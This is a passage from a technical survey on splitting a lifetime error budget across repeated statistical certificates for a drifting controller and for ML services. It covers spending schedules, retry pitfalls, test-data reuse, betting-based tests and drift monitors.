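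The problem is worse if the operators cannot enlarge the sample. *Conformance as a Distribution* (deVadoss, 2026) studies AI systems that regulators withdraw and readmit after a new audit. It points out that with halving and a fixed audit size, certification eventually becomes impossible. If the controller's held-out test always has 371 cases, even a perfect result cannot support an error level below 0.95^371, or 5.4 × 10⁻⁹. The halving schedule falls below that level at the 21st attempt, and the telescoping schedule at the 1,356th.

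The choice among the three slower schedules depends on how long the deployment lasts. *Online control of the familywise error rate* (Tian and Ramdas, 2020) analyses the same problem in hypothesis testing, where scientists test one hypothesis after another and want to limit the chance of ever making a false discovery. In its model, with shares proportional to 1/k^q, slower decay yields more true discoveries over an unlimited run. If testing stops, a series that decays too slowly does worse because it saves budget for tests that never happen. The controller's tables show the same trade-off. The logarithmic schedule needs slightly more samples than the telescoping one at the 12th certificate and fewer at the 120th, when it still has about 10% of the budget left, compared with 0.8% for the telescoping schedule.

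Robertson, Wason and Ramdas (2022) criticise such schedules in their review, *Online multiple hypothesis testing*, because the chance of a discovery tends to zero as the tests go on. This happens when later tests have no more data than earlier ones. Operators who can draw a few dozen extra cases avoid most of the problem. The problem takes a different form for a scenario program, because the sampled program always produces a design and the smaller error level only raises N.

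Recent work on deployed learning systems uses these schedules directly. Dubey and Huo recommend an equal split if the number of certificates has a known cap and inverse squares otherwise. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, use the telescoping schedule to test control policies trained in simulation before they replace the policy in service. In their experiments they reserve 7.5% for all the tests together and another 2.5% for the possibility that the original policy was unsafe. They prove upper and lower bounds on the expected amount of data per test, and both grow in proportion to the logarithm of one over the test's error level, apart from a constant added in the upper bound. The logarithmic cost is therefore not peculiar to scenario programs. (They also recycle the levels of tests that succeed, which lowers the cost further.)

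A schedule should count tests when they start. Trakas and colleagues extend their robot's certification to a series of parallel tests, so that a newer test's certificate can replace one that drift has made too old. Each test receives a share of the error budget when it starts, and the guarantee then covers all certificates jointly, including those from overlapping tests.

### Earlier use in control design

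Control engineers faced the same problem when designing a single controller. A sequential randomised algorithm generates a candidate design, tests it on fresh random cases, and generates another if it fails. Nobody knows in advance how many candidates the algorithm will need, and each test could pass a bad design.

Alamo and colleagues describe the general scheme. They call a sequence of shares that sum to at most one a "failure function" and use 1/k^α, divided by its infinite sum, for any α above 1. They trace the version with α = 2, which is the inverse-square schedule, to work by Oishi in 2007, and the version with α = 1.1 to Dabbene, Shcherbakov and Polyak in 2010. If a test allows no failures, the number of fresh cases at the k-th proposal is about

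(1/ε) ln(ζ(α) k^α / B),

where ζ(α) is the infinite sum. It grows with α ln k, so the tests get larger very slowly.

Alamo and colleagues also show that a valid schedule can be useless if the test is too strict. In their example, a designer picks a number θ between 0 and 1, and a case w, drawn uniformly between −0.08 and 1, violates the specification when w is below θ. The best choice, θ = 0, fails in 7.4% of cases, which is within the 10% limit. Yet with B = 10⁻⁴ and α = 1.1, an algorithm that allows no failures has a better than 98% chance of rejecting all of its first million proposals. Larger tests make this worse, because a design that fails 7.4% of the time will almost surely fail at least once. They fix this by letting the number of tolerated failures rise with k. Under mild conditions, including that good enough proposals keep turning up, the algorithm then finds an acceptable design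 in finite time with probability one.

When an algorithm stops after a known maximum number of proposals, a finite sum of 1/k^α can replace the infinite one, so α no longer has to exceed 1. *Sequential Randomized Algorithms for Convex Optimization in the Presence of Uncertainty* (2013) uses the finite sum, which reduces the number of samples, particularly when the maximum is large. *A Statistical Learning Theory Approach for Uncertain Linear and Bilinear Matrix Inequalities* (2013) recommends α = 0.9 for such algorithms across a wide range of accuracy and confidence levels.

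Setting α = 0 in the finite version gives the equal split. For 120 certificates, α = 0.9 would require 434 cases for the first certificate and 561 for the last, compared with 521 for each under the equal split. A sequential algorithm benefits from early tests that need fewer samples because it may stop after a few of them. The controller's operators expect to use all 120 certificates, so they have less reason to favour the early ones.

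### The cheapest division

For a known number of certificates with the same ε, no division costs fewer samples in total than the equal split. The proof also shows what to do when ε varies. By the simple formula, the k-th certificate costs (2/ε_k)(ln(1/β_k) + d) cases. The operators want to minimise the sum of these costs while keeping the sum of the β_k equal to B. The method of Lagrange multipliers adds a term λ(Σβ_k − B) to the total and sets the derivative with respect to each β_k to zero:

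−2/(ε_k β_k) + λ = 0, so β_k = 2/(λ ε_k).

The cost is a convex function of the levels, so this solution is the minimum. The shares are proportional to 1/ε_k, and choosing λ to use up the budget gives

β_k = B · (1/ε_k) / Σ_j (1/ε_j).

If the violation limits ε_k are all equal, the certificates get equal shares of the error budget. If they differ, a certificate with a stricter limit should get a larger share, because reducing its error level requires more additional samples. The formula does not depend on the number of parameters d.

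Suppose the operators need a limit of 1% in half of the months and 5% in the others. The certificates for the 1% months should then have five times the error level of the rest, 0.014% against 0.0028%. By the simple formula, this saves about 3,500 cases out of 279,000 (1.3%) compared with an equal split. The saving is small because a fivefold change in β changes the logarithm by only 1.6, so most operators can keep the equal split and its simpler bookkeeping.

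Larger departures from the optimum do require more cases. Over 120 certificates at ε = 5%, the simple formula gives a total of about 93,000 cases for the equal split, 107,000 for the telescoping schedule and 271,000 for halving. The telescoping schedule needs 15% more cases than the equal split, but it doesn't require the operators to specify K.

A related problem arises when a single design must satisfy several groups of constraints, each with its own sample. Kariotoglou, Margellos and Lygeros (2014), in *On the computational complexity and generalization properties*, let the designer choose both the violation limit ε_i and the error level β_i for each group. A case counts as a violation if it breaks any group's constraints, so the ε_i must add up to the overall limit, just as the β_i must add up to the overall error level. The paper proves that minimising the total number of samples, as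 given by a formula like that of Alamo and colleagues, is a convex optimisation problem, and it calls the equal split "in general suboptimal".

This is consistent with the result for the controller, because their groups can involve different numbers of variables. If the designer fixes the β_i in advance, standard software can solve the remaining problem, and the best ε_i are proportional to the square root of d_i − 1 + ln(1/β_i). Kariotoglou and colleagues test the approach on a simulated vehicle that has to reach a target in three steps, with 200, 150 and 100 variables. The step with 200 variables should then get a violation limit roughly 1.4 times that of the step with 100. The controller has no total ε to divide, because each month's certificate applies to different cases.

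### Several looks at one sample

In clinical trials, "alpha spending" refers to a different method. Lan and DeMets (1983), in *Discrete sequential boundaries for clinical trials*, wanted to let researchers examine a trial's results before it ends. Each look at the data is another chance to declare a useless treatment effective. Earlier methods required researchers to fix the number of looks in advance, but trial committees often want to change that number.

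Lan and DeMets use a function α*(t) that rises to the trial's full error level at t = 1, where t is the fraction of the planned data collected so far. At the first look, the researchers set the threshold for success so that a useless treatment would cross it with probability α*(t₁). At the next look, they set the threshold so that a useless treatment would cross for the first time there with probability α*(t₂) − α*(t₁). Each threshold depends only on the function and the looks made so far, so researchers can decide the number and timing of further looks as they go. In their later review, *Interim analysis*, DeMets and Lan describe this flexibility as the purpose of the method.

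A second look at the data includes all the patients from the first, so the two results are strongly correlated and their errors tend to coincide. *Programs for Computing Group Sequential Boundaries Using the Lan-DeMets Method* accounts for this overlap by treating the accumulating result as a single random path and computing the chance that it crosses a boundary at any look. For five equally spaced looks with the same threshold and an overall error level of 5%, each look can use a level of about 1.6%, whereas the union bound would allow only 1%.

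The controller's 120 certificates concern different months and often different designs, rather than repeated looks at one question. If the operators draw a fresh sample each time, the errors have no overlap to exploit, so the spending schedules above divide the budget with the union bound alone. Tian and Ramdas, like Robertson and colleagues, distinguish repeated looks at one hypothesis from a sequence of different hypotheses. Robertson and colleagues note that the two can occur together, with several looks at each hypothesis in the sequence.

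If the operators checked the results of a held-out test after every 50 cases and certified the controller as soon as the evidence was strong enough, the month's share of the budget, 0.0083%, would have to cover all the checks in that month. They could divide it with a Lan–DeMets function, but the usual version relies on a normal approximation, which is unreliable at such a small error level with only a few failures. An exact binomial calculation or an anytime-valid bound would be safer.

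*EvoSteer* (2026) solves the combined problem by applying the telescoping schedule twice. The ℓ-th look at the j-th comparison gets the fraction 1/(j(j + 1)ℓ(ℓ + 1)) of the budget, which is then halved because each comparison can err in two directions. The fractions add up to at most one, however many comparisons and looks there are. For the controller, the third look in month 120 would have an error level of 5.7 × 10⁻⁸ before halving. This schedule is simple and valid under any dependence, but it is less efficient than the Lan–DeMets method, which uses the correlation between looks.

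### Using earlier rounds to choose the sample size

All these sample sizes are for the worst case, in which the controller's program always has ten support constraints. If it usually had only five, 354 cases per certificate would be enough, rather than 521. Operators who solve a similar problem every month might be able to learn from past solutions how many support constraints the program usually has.

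*Online Complexity Estimation for Repetitive Scenario Design* proposes a way to estimate the number of support constraints from earlier rounds. After each round, the algorithm records the sample size N and the violation probability of the resulting design. It then fits the Beta distribution for fully supported programs to these records, treating the number of support constraints as an unknown parameter θ. The next round uses the smallest N for which the fitted distribution gives the desired confidence. If the true number of support constraints is the same in every round, the estimate of θ converges to it, and N eventually stays within one sample of the optimum.

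The method has not been shown to work at the error levels a lifetime budget requires. Its experiments used a target of 90% confidence in each round, but the controller needs 99.99%, and 120 monthly results are too few to estimate reliably the rate of an event that should occur once in 12,000 rounds. Even at 90%, the designs met their limit less often than intended in one test problem with 400 variables, where the number of support constraints varied widely. The convergence proof also does not account for drift.

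The algorithm is also hard to use in practice because it requires each design's violation probability. Where this could not be calculated, it was estimated from 10,000 further cases. That is sensible if cases come from a simulator and solving the optimisation problem is the slow part. But the controller's operators have to collect their cases, and the estimate would require far more of them than the 167 it might save. They could use such estimates to plan their data collection, while still issuing certificates on the basis of ten support constraints.

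*On Repetitive Scenario Design* reduces the size of the optimisation problem in a different way. An engineer can use a smaller N, accept a moderate chance that each design fails, and check designs on fresh cases until one passes. For the controller, 209 cases give at least a 60% chance of a design within the 5% limit. With a perfect check, the engineer would need fewer than two attempts on average, and the chance of needing more than 23 is below one in a billion.

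A real check is itself a random test, so each one needs a share of the lifetime error budget. It would also need a great deal of data here, because designs computed from 209 cases have an average violation probability of up to 4.8%, and telling 4.8% from 5.1% takes far more than the 312 cases saved. The paper's argument for the method is that checking whether a design satisfies a case usually takes much less computation than adding that case to an optimisation problem, and that many computers can share the checking. The method therefore suits problems with plentiful simulated cases and slow solvers.

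### Restarting a schedule and outliving the plan

A schedule for dividing the error budget keeps the lifetime total within that budget only if it runs once. Suppose the operators restart the telescoping schedule at k = 1 every January, perhaps because a new team takes over or because the early certificates need fewer samples. Twelve certificates a year use 12/13 of the 1% budget, or 0.92%. After ten years the total is 9.2%, which exceeds the 1% lifetime budget the operators claimed.

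deVadoss calls the extreme form of this a "fixed reset", in which a system gets the full error level each time it returns to service. He describes it as common practice and notes that it controls nothing across episodes: if unacceptable systems keep applying, the chance of certifying at least one tends to 100%. A company can achieve the same effect by splitting one deployment into many and claiming a new budget for each. He suggests that regulators set one budget for the whole company and let it distribute the shares as it wishes. Any weights that sum to at most one preserve the guarantee, but the regulator has to know which deployments belong to the same company.

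An equal split leaves no error budget for a controller that stays in service longer than planned. Two more years of monthly certificates at the same level would raise the total to 1.2%, and the operators would have to announce a weaker guarantee.

Allowing for this at the start requires few extra cases. If the operators plan for 240 certificates instead of 120, each needs 541 cases rather than 521, and planning for 1,200 raises that to 586. They can also split 0.9% equally among the first 120 certificates and hold 0.1% in reserve, which adds three cases to each of them. If the service life is later extended by two years, the reserve covers 24 more certificates at 541 cases each. For an extension without a fixed end, they can allocate the reserve by the telescoping schedule, starting at k = 1 with the 0.1% as its budget. This restart is valid because the reserve was part of the original 1%.

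## Keeping the budget valid when certificates depend on earlier results

The union bound adds up error levels, and it assumes that each certificate has the level its operators wrote down. This is easy to ensure if they plan all 120 certificates in advance and never change the plan. But after a month of near-collisions, they may redesign the controller, order an extra certificate or change an error level, and all of these decisions depend on earlier data. Adding up the levels is then valid only if each certificate has its stated error level given the earlier data and decisions that led to it.

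### The conditional union bound

Let H_k stand for everything the operators know just before they draw the sample for the k-th attempt, including earlier samples, test results and violations in service. From H_k they choose the design problem, the sample size and the error level β_k. Two conditions have to hold:

- Given H_k, the k-th attempt produces a wrong certificate with probability at most β_k.
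- However the deployment unfolds, the levels β₁ + β₂ + … add up to at most the lifetime budget B.

Dubey and Huo prove that the chance of any wrong certificate is then at most B. Let W_k be 1 if attempt k produces a wrong certificate and 0 if it doesn't. The proof has three steps:

1. By the ordinary union bound, the probability of at least one wrong certificate is at most E[W₁] + E[W₂] + …, where E[W_k] is the probability that attempt k produces one.
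2. To find E[W_k], average first over the k-th sample with the history held fixed, and then over the possible histories. The first average is at most β_k by the first condition, so E[W_k] ≤ E[β_k].
3. The sum of the E[β_k] is the expected total that the operators spend. The total never exceeds B, so its expected value doesn't either.

The number of attempts may be random, because W_k and β_k are zero for an attempt that never happens. No step requires the attempts to be independent. Step 3 would work even if only the average total of the β_k stayed within B, but operators can't check an average over histories that never happened, so they should keep the total within B in every case.

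The levels may therefore change during deployment. Suppose the controller's operators start with an equal split and test a fixed design each month on 184 fresh cases, at a level of 0.0083%. In month 30, bad weather interrupts data collection and leaves them with only 149 cases. A test with no failures on 149 cases supports a level of 0.05%. If they assign that level before running the test, they can divide the remaining 0.708% of the budget equally among the other 90 months, at 0.0079% each. Each of those tests then needs 185 cases instead of 184.

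A fresh sample satisfies the first condition because, once the history is fixed, the design problem, N and ε are constants, and the scenario theorem or the held-out test applies as usual. The condition fails when the history already contains information about the sample, or when the operators see the sample before making a choice that they should have made beforehand.

### Choosing the design before its data

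Suppose an engineer runs 20 candidate controllers on the same 184 cases and submits one that passes every case. If all 20 violate their constraints slightly too often, the chance that at least one passes can be up to 0.17%, which is 20 times the stated level. Repeating this every month can raise the total chance of certifying a bad controller during the deployment to 20%, when the budget allows 1%.

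Dubey and Huo measured this effect in a simulated version of their question-answering service. The service returns a set of possible answers to each question, and a miss is a set without the right one. A threshold on the answers' scores determines the size of the sets. The operators choose it from labelled questions, aiming for a miss rate of 10%. When the simulation picked the lowest threshold among 5 candidate systems and kept the questions from the comparison, the average miss rate was 12.5%. With 100 candidates it was 15.9%. When the simulation drew new questions after the choice, the miss rate was about 10% in both cases.

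The engineer has two valid options. She can choose among the 20 candidates using other data, then draw 184 fresh cases to test the winner. The number of candidates doesn't matter here, because the choice is already part of the history when the fresh cases are drawn. Or she can list the 20 candidates in advance and divide the month's level among them. All 20 certificates are then valid together, so she can pick any candidate that passes, but the test needs 242 cases.

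*Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) extends the second option. Engineers assign weights to the possible designs before seeing the data, and can then adjust the system repeatedly on the same data set. The certificate includes a penalty that depends on how far the final choice departs from the declared weights. If the final choice is one of 20 equally weighted designs, the penalty is ln 20, the same amount that the union bound adds to ln(1/β) in the sample-size formula.

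The scenario theorem lets the certification sample determine the 10 parameters, but the engineer must still fix the constraints, the objective and the number of parameters beforehand. Solving versions with 5, 10 and 15 parameters on the same cases and keeping the best counts as three attempts.

### Charging every attempt

People are tempted to try again when a certificate is refused, and refusals are common. *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (2026) notes that this kind of test often ends without a deployment when the sample is small or the risk limit is strict.

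Suppose a controller breaks its constraints in just over 5% of cases, and the operators test it on 90 fresh cases at a level of 1%. It passes with probability 0.95^90, or about 1%. When it fails, they draw another 90 cases and test again. The chance that it has passed at least once is 9.5% after 10 attempts, 50% after 70 and 63% after 100. Every sample is fresh and every test has its stated level, but operators who keep testing until the controller passes are certain to issue a wrong certificate eventually. If they record only the successful test, they count only 1% against the budget for the whole procedure.

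The operators can retry safely if all the attempts share the 1%. Under the telescoping schedule the first attempt gets 0.5% and needs 104 cases, the second gets 0.17% and needs 125, and the tenth needs 182. The chance that the bad controller ever passes is then at most 1%, however many attempts they make.

Retrying is also an inefficient way to certify a good controller. A controller with a true violation probability of 2% has a 41% chance of passing within those ten attempts, which use up to 1,540 cases. A single test on 371 cases that allows nine failures has the same 1% error level and passes that controller 79% of the time.

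Operators may also discard a valid certificate because they dislike its design. This is dangerous because attractive designs tend to come from samples that lack difficult cases. In the earlier example of a capacity that covers 90 sampled loads, an engineer might draw ten samples of 90 loads each and build the smallest of the ten capacities. The smallest capacity falls short most often, so its certificate is wrong whenever any of the ten is wrong. The probability of this is 9.5%.

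Dubey and Huo found the same with real language-model scores. They set a nominal level of 2.5% and redrew the labelled questions until the answer sets looked small enough. The certificate was wrong 16.2% of the time when they counted only one attempt against the budget, and 2.2% of the time when they counted every attempt.

When two certificates share part of their calculation, the operators need to count the error probability of the shared part only once. *Finite-History Outage Certification for Partially Observed Fluid Antenna Receivers* (2026) gives an example from radio engineering. The first certificate has an error probability of 0.05, with 0.024 for estimating the channel's parameters and 0.026 for computing the risk. A second certificate reuses the risk computation but needs a new estimate, which adds another 0.024 and raises the joint error probability to 0.074.

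Dubey and Huo show that a system can return to a configuration that already has a certificate without using a new share of the budget, as long as conditions still match those of the certificate's sample. The controller's drift allowance limits this to configurations certified within the last five months.

### Fixing the level before the result

A held-out test on 371 cases that allows nine failures has an error level of 0.99%. If only six cases fail, the data would also have passed a stricter test that allows six failures and has a level of 0.057%, so the operators may want to deduct only that much from the budget. Suppose they always deduct the level of the strictest test the data would have passed, and nothing when a certificate is refused. A controller just over the 5% limit still gets a certificate 0.99% of the time, but the average deduction per test is about 0.007%, roughly 140 times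 too small.

Statisticians know this problem from significance tests. *Choosing alpha post hoc* (2024) argues that it is likely to occur in any field with several customary thresholds. Suppose a researcher reports significance at 1% when the data allow it and at 5% otherwise. If there is no real effect, 1% of experiments lead to a false claim at the 1% level and another 4% to a false claim at the 5% level. *Axioms for validity* (2026) describes a weaker requirement for levels chosen after the fact: the ratio of the actual error probability to the reported level should be at most 1 on average. The researcher's ratio is

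0.01/0.01 + 0.04/0.05 = 1.8.

*Post-hoc α Hypothesis Testing and the Post-hoc p-value* (Koning, 2023) shows how to meet the weaker requirement. A researcher measures evidence with an e-value, a nonnegative quantity whose expected value is at most 1 when the hypothesis is true, and reports the e-value's reciprocal as the significance level.

This doesn't fix the lifetime budget. Suppose that, for an unacceptable controller, the e-value is 1,000 with probability 0.1% and zero otherwise. The operators then issue a wrong certificate 0.1% of the time, but they charge the budget 0.1% only when they do, so the average charge is 0.0001%. To keep the budget valid, they would have to charge every attempt the largest level they might report, and set that maximum before seeing the result.

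### A protocol for a system that keeps changing

Dubey and Huo combine these rules with a monitor that watches the system in service. Their question-answering service retrieves documents and uses a language model to score possible answers. The operators may replace the model, the document collection or the retrieval software at any time. Each change follows the same order:

1. The operators use everything they know to select the next configuration, and give the attempt a share of a calibration budget, δ_cal.
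2. They draw new labelled questions.
3. From these questions they compute the score threshold and an upper limit on the miss rate, called the *allowance*.
4. They deploy the configuration or discard it. The share is spent either way.

They must also settle the threshold, the allowance and the monitor's next bet before each question arrives.

The threshold is the k-th smallest score among the right answers in the calibration sample. With 100 questions, k = 91 and an error level of 1.25%, the allowance is 17.5%. If the scores have a continuous distribution, the miss rate follows a Beta distribution with parameters 10 and 91. The violation probability of a fully supported scenario program with 10 variables and 100 cases has the same distribution, so this certificate is closely related to the controller's.

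The monitor works like a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets that the system misses more often than its allowance permits. After question t, the wealth is

E_t = E_(t−1) · (1 + λ_t (M_t − b_t)),

where M_t is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, b_t is the allowance and λ_t is the stake, which lies between 0 and 1/b_t. With an allowance of 17.5% and a stake of 1, a miss multiplies the wealth by 1.825 and a correct answer set multiplies it by 0.825. If the system misses exactly 17.5% of the time, these factors average 1, and the wealth has no tendency to grow. By Ville's inequality, a nonnegative process that starts at 1 and never rises in expectation reaches 1/δ_e with probability at most δ_e. The monitor raises an alarm when the wealth reaches that level.

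The allowances themselves may be wrong, so the theorem adds the two budgets:

P(a false alarm ever occurs) ≤ δ_e + δ_cal.

A false alarm is an alarm raised when no configuration has drifted above its certified allowance. The bound holds no matter how many changes the operators make, when they make them, or how they use their past data to decide on them.

The monitor's wealth carries over from one configuration to the next, so weak evidence can accumulate. In a simulation where the configuration changed every 100 questions and the miss rate was four percentage points above the allowance, this monitor detected the excess in 99.9% of runs. Monitors that restarted at each change and split δ_e among the restarts were also valid, but they detected it in 0.6% or 4.5% of runs, depending on the split.

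### Why it is wrong to assume that every certificate is correct

Dubey and Huo show by example that a shorter proof of this theorem misapplies Ville's inequality when operators react to what they observe. That proof assumes that all certificates are correct, applies the inequality to get δ_e, and adds δ_cal for the possibility that the assumption is false.

Suppose the allowance is 5%, the system misses exactly 5% of the time, and δ_e is also 5%. The monitor stakes everything on the first question. A miss raises its wealth to 20, which triggers an alarm, and any other outcome reduces it to zero. If there was no miss, the operators replace the system, and the new certificate has a 5% chance of being wrong. If there was a miss, they keep the old one. All certificates are correct with probability

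0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9525.

Among deployments without a wrong certificate, the share with an alarm is 0.05/0.9525, or 5.25%, which exceeds the 5% from Ville's inequality. This restriction excludes some deployments that began without a miss but none that began with one, so misses look more frequent than they are. If the operators had replaced the system only after a miss, the error would go in the other direction.

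The valid proof uses an imaginary monitor whose wealth drops to zero as soon as a wrong certificate takes effect. Its expected wealth never rises, so it raises an alarm with probability at most δ_e. The real monitor differs from it only if some certificate is wrong, which happens with probability at most δ_cal by the conditional union bound. The controller's operators should be equally careful with statements about violations in service that begin "given that all 120 certificates are correct". The earlier bound on the chance of any violation avoids this conditioning by adding β_total.

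### What the experiments found

In their model-swap experiment, Dubey and Huo replaced a 1.5-billion-parameter language model with a 0.5-billion-parameter one, with a target miss rate of 10%. When they set the threshold from the new model's scores on fresh questions, the miss rate averaged 9.9% over 20,000 redrawn samples. When they set it from the old model's scores on those questions and applied it to the new model, the miss rate averaged 16.4%. In an earlier run, the threshold averaged 5.58 when set for the smaller model and 4.92 when set for the larger one, so using the larger model's lower threshold excluded many right answers.

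In that run, the reverse replacement looked harmless because the larger model, using the smaller model's threshold, missed only 5.4% of the time. But with a different way of scoring answers, moving to a stronger model without recalibration produced a wrong certificate in at least 99.99% of draws. Whether an old threshold is safe for a new model depends on details that operators are unlikely to know in advance.

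Dubey and Huo also replayed stored model scores for the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU-Pro, drawing every question after the first 500 from a single subject. With a total budget of 5%, the monitor raised an alarm within 5,000 questions in all 210 runs with a harmful shift and in none of the 222 runs with a harmless shift or no shift.

This separation is cleaner than one should expect in practice because the runs reused the same questions and thresholds, and the smallest harmful shift that the monitor detected was more than two percentage points above the allowance. With calibration data redrawn for each run, the monitor detected 6.5% of shifts that exceeded the allowance by less than one point, 49% of those between one and two points, and 93% of those between two and four. The replay supports the monitor, but it provides little evidence about the quality of the service because the model was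 barely better than guessing and its answer sets contained 8.6 of the 10 options on average.

A monitor of this kind can't replace the calibration budget, because most wrong certificates are only slightly wrong and leave little evidence. In a simulation with one certificate, the alarm fired within 500 questions in only 7% of the deployments where the certificate was wrong, and within 10,000 questions in 48%. At the controller's 100 cases a month, reaching 10,000 would take more than eight years.

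### Overlapping data windows

Operators often certify from the most recent data. The controller handles 100 cases a month, so a six-month window contains 600 cases, more than the 521 that a scenario program needs under an equal split. Consecutive monthly windows share 500 cases.

The overlap between windows doesn't invalidate the budget if the operators follow a fixed plan, solving the same program every month at the same error level. Without drift, each window on its own is an ordinary random sample, so each certificate holds at its stated error level. The plain union bound applies even though the certificates are dependent.

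The budget can become invalid when engineers adjust the controller in response to earlier data. Suppose they adjust it until it handles all of the 500 older cases, and then test it on the full window. Only the 100 new cases can still reveal a fault. A controller that violates its constraints in 5% of new cases passes all 100 with probability 0.95^100, or 0.59%, which is 71 times the monthly level of 0.0083%. Given the history, most of the sample is no longer random, so the first condition of the conditional union bound fails.

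In *Asynchronous Online Testing of Multiple Hypotheses*, Zrnic, Ramdas and Jordan (2018) point out that when tests share data, it is too much to require validity given the entire past. Their methods let a test's level depend only on results from tests outside its "conflict set", which here is the set of tests that share data with it. For the lifetime budget, step 2 of the proof also works if the history ends where the data window begins. The operators may then test on the last six months of data, but only if they based the design, the level and the decision to run the test on older data. They therefore cannot make any of these choices in response to a problem that appeared during those six months.

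Dubey and Huo recommend that operators choose the new design first, then test it on the next cases that arrive while the old one stays in service. In 24 settings with real model scores and stable traffic, between 2.1% and 2.8% of deployments had a wrong certificate, against a budget of 2.5%, and random variation can explain the excess. Over 20 changes, this method needed 1,000 extra labelled questions, compared with 21,000 when each sample had to be labelled separately. The plan must not change while the cases arrive, and stopping as soon as the result looks good is another form of retrying that isn't counted against the budget.

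For the controller, a held-out test on 184 cases would take about two months of service. A scenario program with 521 cases would take more than five months, by which time drift could have used up the whole allowance. The operators would have to collect additional cases for the scenario program.

### Reusing one test set

When fresh data are too expensive, test data can be reused if the analysis accounts for the reuse. In *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022) consider medical software whose developer keeps proposing modifications and tests them all on one data set. Several of them worked at the US Food and Drug Administration, which was considering how to let manufacturers update such software after its release.

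A developer who reuses a test set can learn about it from the results. Feng and colleagues limit this by reporting only whether each modification passed. The possible histories then form a tree with two branches at every test. Before test t there are 2^(t−1) possible sequences of approvals and refusals, so T tests involve 2^T − 1 possible modifications. The developer's strategy determines what to propose after each sequence, and the proposals depend on the test data only through that sequence. Each possible test therefore has its stated error level, and the union bound applies to the whole tree, including the branches that never occur. If each test used fresh data, the operators could instead condition on the history that happened and would not need to correct for the others.

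For 15 tests, the tree contains 32,767 possible modifications, so an overall error level of 10% leaves 0.0003% for each. If the controller's test allows no failures, each additional use of the test set roughly doubles the tree but requires only about 14 more cases.

Drift limits how long the controller's operators could use one test set. Suppose they collect a new set every five months and run five monthly tests on each. Over ten years, the 24 sets have 31 possible tests each, or 744 in all, and dividing the 1% equally among them requires 219 cases per set. That is 5,256 cases in total, compared with 22,080 for a fresh set of 184 every month. However, each certificate describes conditions when its set was collected, and the engineers must learn nothing about the set except whether each design passed. If they also saw the number of failures, the tree would have many more branches.

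Feng and colleagues simulated a developer who tries to exploit a test set of 100 observations. The initial model was already the best possible, so none of the 50 proposed modifications deserved approval. Testing each modification at the full 10% level led to the approval of at least one inferior model 75% of the time. Performance was measured as the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. It appeared to have improved by at least 0.02, but had actually fallen by 0.025 on average. All the corrected procedures kept the chance of a wrong approval at 10%.

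Correcting equally for the whole tree is safe but stricter than necessary, because most branches never occur and successive modifications resemble one another. To reduce this strictness, graphical procedures give each possible test a share of the error level, and when a modification passes, its share moves to later tests along routes the developer specifies. This keeps the overall guarantee because a correct approval uses none of the allowed error, and after a wrong approval the guarantee has already failed, so reusing the share cannot break it.

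Feng and colleagues add two refinements. The first calculates how strongly the results of consecutive refused modifications are correlated and relaxes the thresholds accordingly. In the second, the developer also writes down a hypothetical series of updates in advance. Nobody deploys these updates or sees their test results, but the procedure can account for how similar they are to the real proposals. If the real proposals follow the hypothetical series closely, the correction grows roughly with T instead of 2^T.

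In a second simulation, the developer retrained a model on new data and could test up to 15 modifications on 800 observations. The average number of approvals depended on the procedure:

| Procedure | Modifications approved |
|---|---|
| Equal correction for the whole tree | 2 |
| Graphical procedure | 4.5 |
| With correlation between consecutive tests | 5 |
| With a hypothetical series of updates | 5.5 |

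The final model scored 0.80 under the last procedure and 0.75 under the equal correction. Feng and colleagues also tested the procedures on intensive-care records, using a model that predicts episodes of low blood pressure 30 minutes ahead. The test set had 500 admissions. The procedures ranked in the same order, but the differences were smaller because the model improved quickly at first and later modifications added little.

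## Getting the same guarantee from fewer samples

With an equal split of the 1%, the controller's operators need 184 clean cases for each monthly held-out test. That figure assumes that they fix the sample size in advance and that a test's share of the budget can't be reused after the test ends. The lifetime guarantee can hold without either assumption. Betting tests let operators stop sampling as soon as the evidence is strong enough, and recycling rules let later tests reuse the shares of earlier ones.

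### Testing by betting

Dubey and Huo's monitor bets that a system has become worse than its allowance. A certification test reverses the bet. It starts from the hypothesis that the controller is unacceptable, meaning that each new case violates the constraints with probability at least ε, and it bets against that hypothesis. The wealth starts at 1, and each case multiplies it by

1 + λ(ε − Z),

where Z is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, and the stake λ lies between 0 and 1/(1 − ε).

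Trakas and colleagues give an example with ε = 10% and λ = 1/2. A clean case multiplies the wealth by 1.05, and a violation multiplies it by 0.55. If violations occur exactly 10% of the time, the average factor is 0.9 × 1.05 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 1. If they occur more often, the average is below 1. Nobody can expect to make money by betting against a true hypothesis, so a large gain is evidence that the hypothesis is false.

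Ville's inequality, which also limits the monitor's false alarms, makes this precise. For an error level of 5%, the argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose the betting stops when the wealth reaches 20, or after some last case if it never does.
2. If the controller is unacceptable, no bet has a positive expected gain, so the average final wealth is at most 1.
3. The wealth is never negative. If it reached 20 with a probability above 5%, the average would exceed 0.05 × 20 = 1, which contradicts step 2.
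4. The last case can be as late as one likes, so the chance that the wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 5%.

For an error level δ, the threshold is 1/δ. The operators may check the wealth after every case and certify the controller when it crosses the threshold. In the example, 62 clean cases in a row are enough, because 1.05^62 is 20.6. With one violation, the test takes 75 cases.

The stake determines how well a test tolerates violations. At the largest stake, 1/(1 − ε), a single violation reduces the wealth to zero, and n clean cases raise it to 1/(1 − ε)^n. This stake gives the earlier test that allows no failures. With smaller stakes, the wealth grows more slowly but can recover from a violation. Trakas and colleagues run several stakes in parallel and average the results, and this average also gives a valid test.

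Suppose the controller's true violation probability is 2%. The best stake is then 0.63, which multiplies the wealth by 1.032 after a clean case and by 0.4 after a violation. At the monthly error level of 0.0083%, the wealth has to reach 12,000, which takes the betting test about 775 cases on average. A fixed-size test with a 90% chance of certifying the same controller needs about 980. However, the betting test's length has a standard deviation of about 300 cases, so in an unlucky month it can need more cases than the fixed-size test.

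### The price of looking at any time

Operators rarely know the true violation probability, so they can't choose the best stake. In *Where Did the Update Go?*, Usama and Qadir (2026) use a standard solution to this problem to audit language model updates. Before training, the developer declares which inputs the update is meant to affect. The audit then checks that the new model's decisions differ from the old one's on at most a share ε of all other inputs. It needs no labels because it only compares the two models.

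Their main test spreads the initial wealth evenly over bets suited to every possible rate of change. If the first t samples show no change, the wealth is

1/((t + 1)(1 − ε)^t).

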